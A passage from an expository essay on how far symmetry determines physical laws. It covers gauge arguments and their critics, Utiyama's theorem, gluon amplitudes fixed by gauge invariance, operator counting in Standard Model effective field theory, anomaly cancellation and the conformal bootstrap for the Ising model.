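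This is a good reason to want local symmetry, but it does not show that local symmetry is necessary. If the photon had a mass μ, for example, the field equation would imply μ²∂^a A_a = 0, an extra condition on A that is compatible with charge conservation. Gomes and colleagues do not claim that local symmetry is the only way to make forces fit charges, and their proof that the force field is massless requires further assumptions about how it couples to matter.

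### Where the new field comes from

Martin also objects that the argument assumes the new field is real instead of deriving it. The argument starts with matter on which no force acts. If A appears only to compensate for a change of phase, it has the form −∂Λ, and F_ab is then zero everywhere. The repaired Lagrangian describes the same free matter in more complicated notation, and the F² term adds nothing. To get electromagnetism, we have to assume that F_ab can be nonzero, which the symmetry doesn't require.

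Lyre, in *The Principles of Gauging* (2001), agrees and proposes that the missing premise is empirical. He distinguishes a particle's inertial charge, which determines how much its phase turns under a transformation, from its field charge, which determines how strongly it acts as a source of the field. Symmetry does not require the two to be equal. If their ratio varied between types of particle, electrons and muons would respond differently to the same electromagnetic field despite having the same electric charge. Experiments show no such difference. Lyre compares the equality of the two charges with the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which physicists also had to discover.

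Neutral particles pose a related puzzle. Charge is not among the textbook argument's starting assumptions, so the argument should apply to them too, yet they don't couple to the electromagnetic field in this way. Gomes and colleagues respond by weakening the conclusion to the claim that gauge symmetry restricts the form an interaction can take but leaves open whether A is zero.

Weatherall and Feintzeig respond by rebuilding the argument in geometry. They attach a separate complex plane to each point of spacetime, forming a vector bundle, and φ assigns to each point a number in that point's plane. The bundle alone does not determine whether the phases at two neighbouring points are the same. Taking a derivative therefore requires a connection, which is a rule for comparing values at neighbouring points. The textbook Lagrangian already contains such a rule, because it treats all the planes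 as copies of a single one.

Any two of these rules differ by a field of the form iA. The A that appears when we let the phase vary therefore only converts one rule into another. Weatherall and Feintzeig agree with the critics that this A does not yet represent a force.

They use the transformations to find out what the Lagrangian depends on. Turning every phase by the same angle changes neither the comparison rule nor the Lagrangian. Turning phases by different angles changes both, unless we transform the rule along with the field. So the Lagrangian depends on a comparison rule but not on any particular labelling of the phases. Philosophers have argued similarly that Newtonian mechanics requires a standard of unaccelerated motion but not the standard of absolute rest that Newton assumed. Used this way, local transformations are a diagnostic test, which greatly weakens Martin's demand for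 a physical reason to impose them.

Weatherall and Feintzeig add new physics at the next step by supposing that the connection has its own equation of motion, rather than being fixed in advance. General relativity treats the geometry of spacetime in the same way. They describe this as a new hypothesis that nothing earlier in the argument implies. On Martin's point about the reality of the field, they therefore concede that the field is an input, but defend the narrower claim that the geometry limits which Lagrangians such a field can have.

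### Utiyama's theorem and the Pauli term

The limit comes from a theorem that Ryoyu Utiyama published in 1956. It applies to Lagrangians that depend on a connection and its first derivatives, and on nothing else apart from the bundle. Weatherall and Feintzeig express this last condition as invariance under local transformations. Utiyama proved that every such Lagrangian is a function of the curvature. If we carry a phase around a small closed loop, using the connection to compare each point with the next, the phase may come back turned by some angle. The curvature gives this angle per unit of area, and in electromagnetism it is F_ab.

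A short calculation shows why the theorem holds for electromagnetism. A Lagrangian built from A and its first derivatives depends on 20 numbers at each point, 4 for A and 16 for the derivatives. A local transformation shifts A_a by −∂_aΛ and ∂_a A_b by −∂_a∂_bΛ. At any one point we can choose ∂_aΛ to make A_a zero, so the Lagrangian cannot depend on A_a. Because ∂_a∂_bΛ is symmetric in a and b, we can choose it to cancel the symmetric part of ∂_a A_b, so the Lagrangian cannot depend on that part either. It can therefore depend only on the 6 numbers in F_ab.

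Lorentz invariance reduces the six components of F_ab to two independent quantities, which in suitable units are E² − B² and E·B, where E is the electric field and B the magnetic field. Any function of these two quantities satisfies every requirement, so infinitely many forms remain possible. Physicists get Maxwell's theory by keeping only the lowest-order nonzero terms in F_ab. These are quadratic, because F_ab is antisymmetric and the metric is symmetric, so contracting a single F_ab with the metric gives zero. One quadratic term, F_ab F^ab, is proportional to E² − B². The other, E·B, requires a choice between left-handed and right-handed coordinates, and it doesn't affect the classical equations of motion because it is a total derivative.

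Weatherall and Feintzeig apply the same reasoning to Yang–Mills theory, which generalises electromagnetism to groups in which the order of transformations can matter. Theories of this type describe the strong and weak forces. The Yang–Mills Lagrangian is the only one, up to a constant factor, that is quadratic in the curvature and uses only the metrics already present. Gauge symmetry does not justify stopping at quadratic order, which is a truncation like the limit on derivatives in Lovelock's theorem.

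Martin's remaining objection is that even this does not determine how the field interacts with matter. His example is a Pauli term, which for the scalar field is proportional to

i F^ab (D_a φ)* (D_b φ).

Under a local transformation, D_b φ gains a factor e^(iΛ) and (D_a φ)* gains a factor e^(-iΛ), while F^ab does not change. The Pauli term is therefore gauge invariant, and it is also Lorentz invariant. According to Martin, the usual Lagrangian is the simplest one that has both symmetries, gives second-order equations and is renormalizable, which roughly means that a finite number of measured constants is enough to make its predictions finite. If renormalizability excludes the Pauli term, gauge symmetry explains less of the Lagrangian's form.

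Utiyama's theorem does not answer this objection, because it covers only terms made from the connection, and the Pauli term also contains matter. Weatherall and Feintzeig leave the term out because nothing in their construction introduces it. This is a reason not to add the term, but it does not prove that the term is absent, and they acknowledge that the term would need no additional structure. They also accept that physicists need several considerations, including experiments, to arrive at a full theory.

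Gomes and colleagues get a stricter result in ordinary quantum mechanics. Multiplying a particle's wavefunction by a phase that depends on position shifts its momentum P by the gradient of that phase. They assume that the particle's mass times its velocity shifts by the same amount. The difference between the two then stays fixed under every change of phase, so it can depend only on position. If we call it A(x), it follows that the Hamiltonian is

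H = (P − A)²/2m + V(x),

which is exactly the textbook form. But the assumption about velocity does much of the work. It already implies that momentum and mass times velocity differ only by a function of position, which rules out most other Hamiltonians before the derivation begins.

### Gluon amplitudes from invariance alone

Changing the phase only changes the description, so it is odd that invariance under such changes restricts anything. Arkani-Hamed, Rodina and Trnka (2016), in *Locality and Unitarity from Singularities and Gauge Invariance*, remark that gauge invariance can be an empty requirement, because the Stueckelberg trick of adding extra fields makes any theory gauge invariant. For massless particles without extra fields, however, the argument Weinberg used for soft photons shows that an amplitude must become zero when we replace a particle's polarisation ε with its momentum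 p. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues define gauge invariance by this condition and ask how much it determines without any Lagrangian.

Their main example is the scattering of n gluons, the massless spin-1 carriers of the strong force. They work at tree level, the leading approximation, in which the diagrams contain no closed loops. Gluon amplitudes split into pieces in which the particles have a fixed order around a circle, and the argument deals with one piece at a time. The candidates are sums of fractions, one for each cubic graph, which is a diagram whose lines meet in threes:

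Σ N / (P₁² P₂² … P²ₙ₋₃).

Each P is the total momentum flowing through one of the graph's n − 3 internal lines. The numerator N can be any polynomial that contains each of the n polarisations once and n − 2 momenta. Locality here means that the denominators match cubic graphs, so the expression becomes infinite only where a diagram of particles meeting and separating allows it. Unitarity, which the candidates do not have to satisfy, means that at each of these infinities, called poles, the amplitude splits into a product of two smaller amplitudes.

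If we impose gauge invariance for n − 1 of the n gluons, only the Yang–Mills amplitude remains, up to an overall constant. The condition for the last gluon then holds automatically.

The limit of n − 2 momenta is essential. With n momenta, invariants are easy to construct, because p_μ ε_ν − p_ν ε_μ vanishes when ε is replaced by p, and we can multiply one such factor for each particle in many ways. These invariants correspond to interactions with more derivatives, so this uniqueness theorem also depends on a truncation. With only n − 2 momenta, no single graph is invariant and different graphs must cancel one another, which relates their coefficients.

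For four gluons, two graphs fit the fixed order, with denominators s = (p₁ + p₂)² and t = (p₁ + p₄)². Rodina (2017), in *Uniqueness from gauge invariance and the Adler zero*, counts 30 possible terms for each graph, or 60 in total. Of each graph's 30 terms, 6 pair all the polarisations with one another, as in (ε₁·ε₂)(ε₃·ε₄)(p₁·p₄), and 24 pair two polarisations with each other and two with momenta. Gauge invariance for three of the gluons gives linear equations for the 60 coefficients, and the only solution is the four-gluon amplitude. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues show that we can write this amplitude as four factors of p_μ ε_ν − p_ν ε_μ divided by st. Gauge invariance is obvious in that form, but locality is not, because no graph in this order has both s and t in its denominator.

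The general proof works by induction. Suppose the amplitude Aₙ is the only survivor for n gluons, and take any survivor for n + 1. Let one gluon, with polarisation ε, have a momentum q that approaches zero. The part of the expression that grows fastest comes from graphs in which this gluon attaches to one of its two neighbours in the order, gluons 1 and n. Gauge invariance for the soft gluon forces this part into the form

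[(ε·p₁)/(q·p₁) − (ε·pₙ)/(q·pₙ)] × Bₙ.

The bracket is Weinberg's soft factor for this ordering. Bₙ meets all the original requirements for n gluons, so by assumption it equals Aₙ.

The next step is to subtract the true amplitude for n + 1 gluons from the candidate. The fastest-growing parts cancel, and everything left contains at least one factor of q in the numerator. That leaves at most n − 2 momenta to make the expression invariant for n − 1 other gluons. Rodina proves that this is too few, so the difference is zero at every order in q and the candidate is the true amplitude.

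Unitarity follows because n − 1 gauge-invariance conditions are enough to fix an n-gluon amplitude. The unique expressions for two smaller groups of gluons can be joined through an intermediate gluon without checking gauge invariance for that gluon. Their product is gauge invariant for all the outer gluons. Only one such expression exists, so the full amplitude's residue at the pole must equal this product.

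The same reasoning works for gravitons, with 2(n − 2) momenta in the numerator and graphs in every order, and the only expression that remains is the amplitude of general relativity. Uniqueness is also useful in practice, because anyone who finds an expression with the required properties knows that it is the amplitude without a separate calculation. For example, a gluon amplitude contains a numerator and a group-theoretic factor for each graph. If the numerators obey the same identities as those factors, we can replace each factor with a second copy of the numerator. The result is gauge invariant and has 2(n − 2) momenta in its numerators, so it must be the graviton amplitude.

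Arkani-Hamed and colleagues also conjectured that locality need not be assumed separately. They allowed any n − 3 factors of P² in the denominator, including repeated factors and combinations that match no graph, and checked by brute force that the answer is still unique for up to five gluons. Rodina then proved the conjecture for gluons and gravitons. He writes out the proof for five gluons, where his general form has about 7,500 terms, and explains how it extends to other cases. There is no solution with fewer than n − 3 factors, and with more, the solutions are the amplitude multiplied by extra poles.

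Some assumption about the denominators is still necessary. If we write the four-gluon amplitude as N/(st) and replace s and t with the mixtures s′ = s cos θ − t sin θ and t′ = t cos θ + s sin θ, the resulting expression N/(s′t′) is still gauge invariant for every angle θ, but its poles don't correspond to any particle process.

The proofs also treat the number of spacetime dimensions as arbitrary. In four dimensions, at most four vectors can be independent, so five or more particles bring extra relations that might allow extra solutions. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues consider such solutions overwhelmingly unlikely, and Rodina says they would be very surprising, but neither paper rules them out.

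### Scalar particles

Particles without spin have no polarisations, so they have no comparable gauge condition, and locality determines much less. In the simplest theory of interacting scalars, in which lines also meet in threes, the candidates for four particles are

n₁/s + n₂/t + n₃/u,

where u = (p₁ + p₃)² and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are constants. Each term is Lorentz invariant and has an allowed pole, and nothing relates the constants to one another. To make them equal, we have to impose unitarity separately, by requiring that the amplitude at each pole be the product of the same two three-particle amplitudes.

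Some scalar theories have a condition that plays the role of gauge invariance. In the non-linear sigma model, which physicists use for pions at low energy, the amplitude vanishes when any particle's momentum goes to zero. No single graph with the minimum number of momenta meets this condition for every particle, so the graphs' contributions must again cancel. Rodina proves that if the poles match graphs in which four lines meet at each vertex, imposing the condition on n − 1 of the n particles leaves only the sigma model's amplitude, and unitarity then follows.

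## What symmetry leaves open

The uniqueness results for gravity and the gauge forces all depend on a truncation, such as Lovelock's limit to second derivatives. Without one, the same symmetries allow infinitely many laws. Particle physicists rank the possible terms by a number called the mass dimension. This ranking makes it possible to tell how much of "nearly determined" is due to symmetry and how much is due to truncation.

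### Mass dimension

In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant equal 1, mass and energy have the same unit, and length has the inverse unit. Every quantity then has units of mass to some power, called its mass dimension. The action has dimension 0 and is the integral of the Lagrangian over three directions of space and one of time. Each direction has dimension −1, so every term in the Lagrangian must have dimension 4.

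This requirement fixes the dimensions of the fields. A derivative has dimension 1, so the term |∂φ|² gives a scalar field φ dimension 1. For fermions, the family that includes electrons and quarks, the corresponding term has two fields and one derivative, so each field has dimension 3/2. The field strength F_ab has dimension 2.

Physicists calculate a term's dimension by adding the dimensions of its fields and derivatives, leaving out the constant in front. The coupling of the electron to the Higgs field has dimension 3/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4, so its constant is a pure number. The electron's Pauli term has two electron fields and one F_ab, for a dimension of 5, so its constant must be a number divided by a mass.

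### Renormalizability and the electron's magnetism

Beyond the leading approximation, calculations add up every momentum that particles could have in closed loops, and the sums are often infinite. In the late 1940s physicists learned to absorb the infinities of electromagnetism into a few measured constants, such as the electron's mass and charge. With terms of dimension above four, a finite number of constants is no longer enough. *The Standard Model effective field theory at work* (Isidori, Wilsch and Wyler, 2023) explains that a diagram that uses a dimension-five term twice can produce an infinity that only a dimension-six term can cancel. Using the dimension-six term twice then requires a dimension-eight term, and so on without end. Renormalizability, the demand that finitely many constants be enough, therefore excludes terms of dimension above four. The Standard Model is the most general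 renormalizable Lagrangian for its fields and gauge group.

In a 2017 interview, CERN Courier's *Model physicist*, Weinberg said that "symmetry is not enough by itself." His example was the electron's magnetic moment, which measures how strongly the electron behaves like a small magnet. Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 gives it a definite value, and Julian Schwinger calculated in 1948 that quantum effects raise that value by about 0.1 per cent. The symmetries of electromagnetism permit a Pauli term, which would change the value by an arbitrary amount, so only the requirement of renormalizability excluded it.

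Dirac could have left the term out because it was ugly. In his 1996 talk, Weinberg called such reasoning a good strategy but a bad rationale, since it does not explain why nature should be simple. Renormalizability, which seemed to explain this, does so only for a theory that holds at all energies. Otherwise, unknown physics at high energy could remove the infinities instead. Requiring renormalizability would also exclude gravity, since the symmetries of general relativity allow no renormalizable interactions between gravitons.

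### Small terms instead of forbidden ones

Most particle physicists now treat the Standard Model as an effective field theory, an approximation that works at low energies. Weinberg (2021), in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, describes this as a "new and cooler view". The Lagrangian contains every term that the symmetries allow:

L = L_SM + Σ C Q / Λ^(d−4)

Here L_SM is the Standard Model, Q stands for each allowed term of dimension d above four, and C is a pure number. Λ is the energy at which new physics appears. At a lower energy E, a term of dimension d typically changes the result by a fraction of about (E/Λ)^(d−4), so only finitely many of the infinitely many terms matter at any given accuracy. Relativistic corrections to Newtonian mechanics shrink in the same way, with v²/c² in place of E/Λ.

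Weinberg put Λ somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the energy contained in a proton's mass. For a collision at 1,000 GeV and Λ = 10¹⁵ GeV, a dimension-five term contributes

10³ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻¹²,

or one part in a trillion, and a dimension-six term contributes 10⁻²⁴. No collider could detect either. On this view the Standard Model looks renormalizable because the other terms are too small to see.

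Neutrino masses are the best evidence that such terms exist. The Standard Model's dimension-four terms leave neutrinos massless, but the only dimension-five term gives them a mass, which *Five lectures on effective field theory* estimates as (250 GeV)²/Λ. With Λ = 10¹⁵ GeV, this is about 0.06 electronvolts, or about one eight-millionth of the electron's mass. Isidori and colleagues take the sum of the three neutrino masses to lie between 0.03 and 0.3 electronvolts, so the estimate is about right.

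This success is weaker than a prediction. Weinberg acknowledged that Bruno Pontecorvo had already proposed neutrino masses to explain a shortage of neutrinos from the sun. Experiments measure only the ratio C/Λ, so a smaller C would allow a lower Λ. And theories with additional particles can give neutrinos mass without the dimension-five term.

### Counting the terms

The gauge group of the Standard Model is SU(3)×SU(2)×U(1). SU(3) acts on the three "colours" of quarks and produces the strong force. SU(2) mixes pairs of fields called doublets, such as the electron and its neutrino, and U(1) is a group of phases like the one in electromagnetism. SU(2) and U(1) together produce the weak and electromagnetic forces.

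Every dimension-five term this group allows can be found by elimination. The dimensions of fermion fields alone cannot add up to 5, and neither can those of field strengths alone. Five Higgs fields, or three with a field strength, contain an odd number of doublets, which SU(2) forbids. Two fermions with a field strength make a Pauli term, which joins a left-handed fermion to a right-handed one. SU(2) forbids this too, because only the left-handed one belongs to a doublet. Adding derivatives does not make any of these combinations allowed. The only remaining combination is two fermions with two Higgs fields, and its charges balance only if both fermions are lepton doublets, which each hold an electron and a neutrino or their heavier relatives.

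The full gauge group thus rules out the electron's Pauli term at dimension five. But multiplying the term by a Higgs field supplies the missing doublet and gives an allowed term of dimension six. Symmetry therefore reduces the correction to the electron's magnetic moment but does not remove it.

Eliminating terms by hand soon becomes unreliable. Wilfried Buchmüller and Daniel Wyler listed the dimension-six terms in 1986, but according to Isidori and colleagues, nobody had a complete list without duplicates until 2010. Henning, Lu and colleagues automated the count in *2, 84, 30, 993, 560, 15456, 11962, 261485, ...* (2015). They used a Hilbert series, a power series whose coefficients give the number of independent invariants made from each combination of fields.

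A single complex field φ with phase symmetry shows how this works. Let φ and φ* be mere labels, and let z = e^(iθ) record the effect of turning the phase by θ. The expression

1 / [(1 − φz)(1 − φ*/z)]

expands into every product of φ's and φ*'s, each multiplied by z once for every φ and divided by z once for every φ*. Averaging over all angles θ removes every product in which the powers of z do not cancel. The result is

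1 / (1 − φφ*) = 1 + φφ* + (φφ*)² + …

so there is exactly one invariant for each equal number of φ's and φ*'s. The same averaging can count the invariant polynomials of any list of inputs, including those of a learned function.

For the Standard Model, Henning and colleagues average over the Lorentz group and the gauge group, and include only antisymmetric combinations of identical fermions. They then remove duplicates, which are terms that differ by a total derivative or can be converted into one another using the equations of motion. Some total derivatives are identically zero, and subtracting those removes too much, which is why an earlier count missed 62 terms at dimension eight. Fonseca (2019), in *Enumerating the operators of an effective field theory*, multiplied the fields together directly and reproduced the totals up to dimension 15.

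The table gives the number of independent terms, counting each complex term as two. A generation is one full set of quarks and leptons. Nature has three generations, which differ in mass. SU(5) and SO(10) are larger groups that physicists have proposed as a single origin for the three Standard Model groups.

| Dimension | Standard Model, one generation | Standard Model, three generations | SU(5), three generations | SO(10), three generations |
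|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 84 | 3,045 | 549 | 170 |
| 7 | 30 | 1,542 | 432 | 0 |
| 8 | 993 | 44,807 | 8,761 | 1,639 |
| 9 | 560 | 90,456 | 12,392 | 0 |
| 10 | 15,456 | 2,092,441 | 252,626 | 31,059 |

The number of terms grows exponentially with dimension. *Efficient Hilbert Series for Effective Theories* (Marinissen, Rahn and Waalewijn, 2020) extended the count to dimension 20, where a single generation has 27,410,087,742 terms.

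The one-generation numbers go up and down because terms of odd dimension must change baryon number, lepton number or both, while terms of even dimension need not. Baryon number is the number of quarks minus antiquarks, divided by three, and lepton number is the number of leptons minus antileptons. *Baryon Number, Lepton Number, and Operator Dimension in the Standard Model* (2016) proves that if a term changes these by ΔB and ΔL, its dimension is even when (ΔB − ΔL)/2 is even and odd when that number is odd. For a term that changes neither, that number is zero, so its dimension is even.

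Larger groups shorten the list of allowed terms and gather the fermions into fewer fields. A generation takes five fields in the Standard Model, two in SU(5) and one in SO(10), so one constant replaces many. At dimension six, SO(10) leaves about one term for every 18 in the Standard Model. But its list is still infinite, and it grows from 170 terms at dimension six to 31,059 at dimension ten. Fonseca chose the SU(5) and SO(10) models only to show the effect of a larger group, and gave each one scalar field, which contains the Higgs. Realistic versions need more scalars to break the large group down to the observed one, and these would add terms.

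### Accidental symmetries

Truncation can also create symmetries that nobody assumed. Physicists call a symmetry accidental if the Lagrangian has it only because the fields, the imposed symmetries and the limit on the dimension of terms allow no term that would break it. *Lectures on Effective Field Theory* (2015) gives the mirror symmetry of the theory of electrons and photons as a simple example.

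Baryon number conservation is the most important case. SU(3) requires quarks to appear in a term either paired with antiquarks, which leaves baryon number unchanged, or in threes. Three quark fields have dimension 9/2, and Lorentz invariance requires an even number of fermions, so the lowest-dimension term that changes baryon number has three quarks and a lepton, with dimension 6. At dimension four and below, the theory therefore conserves baryon number apart from very small quantum effects, although nobody built that conservation into it. Of the 84 dimension-six terms for one generation, 8 change baryon number.

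These terms would let protons decay. The proton is the lightest particle with baryon number, so if baryon number were exactly conserved, it would have nothing to decay into. Nobody has seen a proton decay, which according to Isidori and colleagues puts Λ above 10¹⁶ GeV for terms that contain only first-generation particles, if C is near 1. Weinberg expected to see the decay eventually, partly because the early universe contained about one extra quark for every billion quark–antiquark pairs, an excess that is hard to explain if baryon number is exactly conserved. Lepton number is also an accidental symmetry, and the dimension-five term breaks it. If that term is the source of neutrino masses, those masses are already evidence that lepton number is not exactly conserved.

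*Chiral Symmetries in the Standard Model of Particle Physics and its Extensions* (2026) treats it as a general result of effective field theories that accidental symmetries break once all the allowed terms are present. Such symmetries are a concrete case of what Marc Lange calls by-products of the laws. A physicist in 1960 who required every future theory to conserve baryon number, because every known process did, might have ruled out the correct theory. A symmetry's holding in all the data is therefore not enough to justify imposing it as a constraint.

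A high Λ explains why baryon number is so well conserved, but the same reasoning fails badly for terms of dimension below four. Their constants contain positive powers of mass, so we would expect them to be enormous. The Higgs mass term has dimension two, and we would expect it to give a mass of around 10¹⁵ GeV, but the measured mass is 125 GeV. The cosmological constant is also far smaller than expected, and Weinberg said that nobody has a good explanation for either. New particles at a few thousand GeV could account for the Higgs mass, but if Λ were that low for every term, protons would decay quickly. Isidori and colleagues point out that different terms may have different scales, because terms that respect a symmetry do not generate ones that break it. Some terms could therefore have a low scale, but experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have found no clear sign of one.

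### The choices and constants that remain

Everything so far takes the gauge group and the particles as given. Weinberg's choice of SU(2)×U(1) in 1967 shows where they come from. He started with the electron and neutrino, which experiments had already found, and looked for the largest group that could act on them. This was SU(2)×U(1)×U(1). He dropped one U(1) because it would have produced a long-range force between electrons that nobody observes. For the Higgs, he chose the simplest field that could give mass to both the electron and the carriers of the weak force. Other possibilities remained open until experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012.

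Symmetry does not fix the number of generations, N, either. Henning and colleagues give their counts of allowed terms as formulas in N, such as N² + N for dimension five, and any value of N gives a list of allowed terms. Symmetry also does not exclude particles that the gauge group leaves unchanged, such as right-handed neutrinos.

After all these choices, the terms up to dimension four still contain 19 constants, which we can count from the Lagrangian that Isidori and colleagues write down. The Higgs field couples to fermions through three 3×3 matrices of complex numbers, or 54 real numbers. Most of these depend only on how we label the particles. There are five kinds of fermion field with three copies each, and mixing the copies of one kind takes 9 parameters, so there are 45 ways to relabel. Four of them leave the matrices unchanged. They are the accidental symmetries, one for baryon number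 and one for the lepton number of each generation. The other 41 remove 41 of the 54 numbers, leaving 13:

- 9 masses of quarks and charged leptons
- 4 numbers that describe how quarks of different generations mix

Three force strengths, two constants for the Higgs field and one for the gluon version of the E·B term bring the total to 19. If neutrino masses come from the dimension-five term, that term adds 12 numbers. It also breaks the three lepton symmetries, so the corresponding relabellings can now remove 3 of the 12, leaving 9 new constants.

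Weinberg spent the summer of 1972 trying to explain the pattern of quark and lepton masses, and in 2017 he said he was no closer to an answer.

In general, then, symmetry organizes an infinite list of terms, truncation makes the list finite, and measurement supplies the constants. As Cohen (2019) notes in *As Scales Become Separated*, one advantage of this method is that it gives the number of constants needed for any chosen accuracy. For the Standard Model, that number is small at dimension four and in the thousands at dimension six. Truncation works only because the energies physicists can reach are far below Λ. If those energies were close to Λ, all the terms would be about equally large, and the same symmetries would determine very little.

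## Consistency conditions that shrink the set of theories

Ranking terms by dimension doesn't help at energies near Λ, or in a magnet or fluid at its critical point. In these cases, physicists can set the Lagrangian aside and ask which theories are self-consistent. Requiring self-consistency often leaves far fewer theories than requiring the right symmetries alone.

An invariance requires a law to treat two situations alike, such as an experiment and the same experiment after a rotation. A consistency condition concerns a single situation. It requires that different ways of calculating a quantity agree, or that the result be possible. Unitarity, for example, rules out any theory that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, whatever its symmetries. Crossing requires that different readings of a collision, called channels, give the same amplitude. We can read a collision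 of four particles as 1 and 2 merging and then turning into 3 and 4, or we can group the particles differently. A theory must also be free of harmful anomalies. An anomaly occurs when the quantum theory lacks a symmetry that the Lagrangian has.

Invariance and consistency overlap, since gauge invariance of the leading gluon amplitudes implies their unitarity. But we can check a Lagrangian's symmetry one term at a time, while consistency usually depends on the whole theory, including all its particles.

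### Anomalies and the charges of quarks and leptons

Anomalies come from diagrams in which a closed loop of fermions connects three force carriers. Baryon number has an anomaly, so quantum effects violate it very slightly. This is harmless because no force carrier couples to baryon number. An anomaly in a gauge symmetry makes the theory inconsistent, because the redundant part of a force carrier's polarisation no longer drops out of every amplitude, as it must, and probabilities don't add up to one.

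Each fermion in the loop contributes the product of its three charges. Left-handed and right-handed fermions contribute with opposite signs, so for convenience the table replaces each right-handed particle in one generation of the Standard Model with its left-handed antiparticle, which has the opposite charge. Hypercharge is the U(1) charge.

| Field | Copies | Hypercharge | Contribution to the sum | Contribution to the sum of cubes |
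|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark doublet | 6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/36 |
| Up antiquark | 3 | −2/3 | −2 | −8/9 |
| Down antiquark | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Lepton doublet | 2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Positron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 0 | 0 |

The sum has to be zero because of loops that connect one U(1) carrier to two gravitons, and the sum of cubes because of loops with three U(1) carriers. Loops with two gluons involve only quarks, and loops with two SU(2) carriers involve only doublets, which gives two more conditions. If we treat the five hypercharges in the table as unknowns q, u, d, l and e, in that order, the four conditions are

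2q + u + d = 0

3q + l = 0

6q + 3u + 3d + 2l + e = 0

6q³ + 3u³ + 3d³ + 2l³ + e³ = 0.

The first three give d = −2q − u, l = −3q and e = 6q. Substituting these into the last one leaves

q (u + 4q)(u − 2q) = 0.

Nature has u = −4q. The solution u = 2q is the same theory with the names of the up and down antiquarks exchanged. In both cases the ratios of the hypercharges are fixed, and their overall scale is a convention because we can absorb it into the strength of the force. The other possibility is q = 0, where only the two antiquarks have hypercharge and their values are opposite. In that case, a single Higgs field could not give mass to both the electron and the up quark.

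These conditions explain why a hydrogen atom is neutral, which the symmetries alone do not. In a doublet, the electric charge is the hypercharge plus ½ for the upper member and minus ½ for the lower one. Let q be the hypercharge of the quark doublet and l that of the lepton doublet. A proton contains two up quarks and a down quark, so its charge is 3q + ½, and the electron's charge is l − ½. The condition 3q + l = 0 makes these charges exactly opposite.

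As with the free particle, the result depends on the candidate set. If each generation also has a right-handed neutrino, whose antiparticle has hypercharge n, the conditions allow

u = −q − x, d = −q + x, l = −3q, e = 3q + x, n = 3q − x

for any x. The ratios are then no longer fixed, although hydrogen is still neutral. They become fixed again if the right-handed neutrino has a mass term that pairs it with itself, since hypercharge conservation then requires n = 0. Anomalies also say nothing about the number of generations, because they cancel within each one.

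### The conformal bootstrap

The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. At a critical temperature, patches of aligned magnets occur at every size, so the pattern looks statistically the same after magnification. The theory of this critical point has conformal symmetry, which includes changes of scale that vary from place to place but preserve angles. The same theory describes the critical point of water (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024, *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*).

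The two most important quantities in the model are σ, the local direction of the magnets, and ε, the local energy. Flipping every magnet changes the sign of σ and leaves ε unchanged. Each quantity, or operator, has a scaling dimension Δ, which means that the correlation between its values at two points a distance r apart falls as 1/r^(2Δ). These dimensions determine numbers that laboratories can measure, such as the exponent ν = 1/(3 − Δε) with which the size of the largest patches grows near the critical temperature.

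Conformal symmetry fixes the form of correlations between two or three points, apart from the dimensions and some constants λ. Crossing restricts these numbers. To calculate the correlation of σ at four points, we can replace the values at points 1 and 2 by a sum over single operators O, with coefficients λ_O, and do the same for points 3 and 4. We could equally have paired 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. The results agree if

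Σ λ_O² F_O = 0,

where F_O is the difference between the contributions of O in the two channels. Conformal symmetry determines the function F_O once we know Δσ and the dimension and spin of O. Unitarity makes every λ_O a real number, so no λ_O² is negative.

The conformal bootstrap uses this equation to rule out guesses for Δσ and Δε. A computer searches for a linear rule that turns each function F_O into a number. The number must be zero or positive for every operator the guess allows, and strictly positive for the identity operator, which is always present. If the computer finds such a rule, applying it to the equation gives a positive total where the equation requires zero, so no consistent theory has those dimensions. If it finds none, the guess remains possible for now.

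In 2012 Sheer El-Showk and colleagues used the correlation of four σ's to find the largest possible Δε for each Δσ. The resulting curve has a kink very close to the values already known for the Ising model. This suggested that the model lies at the kink, but everything below the curve was still allowed, so the kink gives the Ising dimensions only if we assume the model is there.

Two further steps turned the allowed region near the kink into an isolated island. *Precision Islands in the Ising and O(N) Models* (Kos, Poland and colleagues, 2016) describes how the group's earlier work combined three correlations: four σ's, two σ's with two ε's, and four ε's. That work also assumed that σ and ε are the only relevant operators without spin. An operator is relevant if its dimension is below 3, and each relevant operator corresponds to something an experimenter has to tune to reach the critical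 point. A magnet has two such controls, temperature and the external magnetic field. The assumption therefore rests on observations of real magnets and does not follow from symmetry or consistency.

In 2016, Kos and colleagues improved the test by requiring that only one operator have the dimension of ε. The earlier test had allowed several, each with its own ratio of λ_εεε to λ_σσε. The group tried each possible ratio in turn, which let them exclude many more points, and then took the union of the points that remained for each ratio. The resulting island was much smaller and gave Δσ and Δε almost a hundred times more precisely than the best simulations of the time.

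Chang and colleagues then added the stress tensor, the operator that describes the flow of energy and momentum. Its conservation imposes extra equations and ties some of its coefficients to Δσ and Δε. The allowed region became 40 to 50 times smaller. They let the computer use rules of the same complexity as in 2016, so the reduction comes from the added correlations.

| Method | Δσ between | Δε between |
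|---|---|---|
| Kos and colleagues: σ and ε, with a single ε | 0.5181479 and 0.5181499 | 1.412615 and 1.412635 |
| Chang and colleagues: the stress tensor as well | 0.518148782 and 0.518148830 | 1.41262499 and 1.41262557 |
| Recent Monte Carlo simulation | 0.518122 and 0.518162 | 1.41252 and 1.41278 |

Chang and colleagues repeated the calculation with better methods and found that the 2016 intervals were slightly too narrow. Their own intervals are rigorous bounds, given the assumptions, while a simulation's error is a statistical estimate.

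The bootstrap has also helped judge a disputed measurement. A related model with a continuous symmetry describes liquid helium as it becomes a superfluid. An experiment aboard the space shuttle and a precise simulation disagreed by about eight standard deviations on how the heat capacity behaves near this transition. The 2016 island for this model favoured the simulation but was too large to resolve the disagreement.

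The calculations behind these results test only some of the consequences of crossing, because a computer cannot check them all. This truncation can only leave in wrong theories that a fuller test would reject. It is much safer than truncating a Lagrangian, which can discard the correct theory and was not needed for these results.

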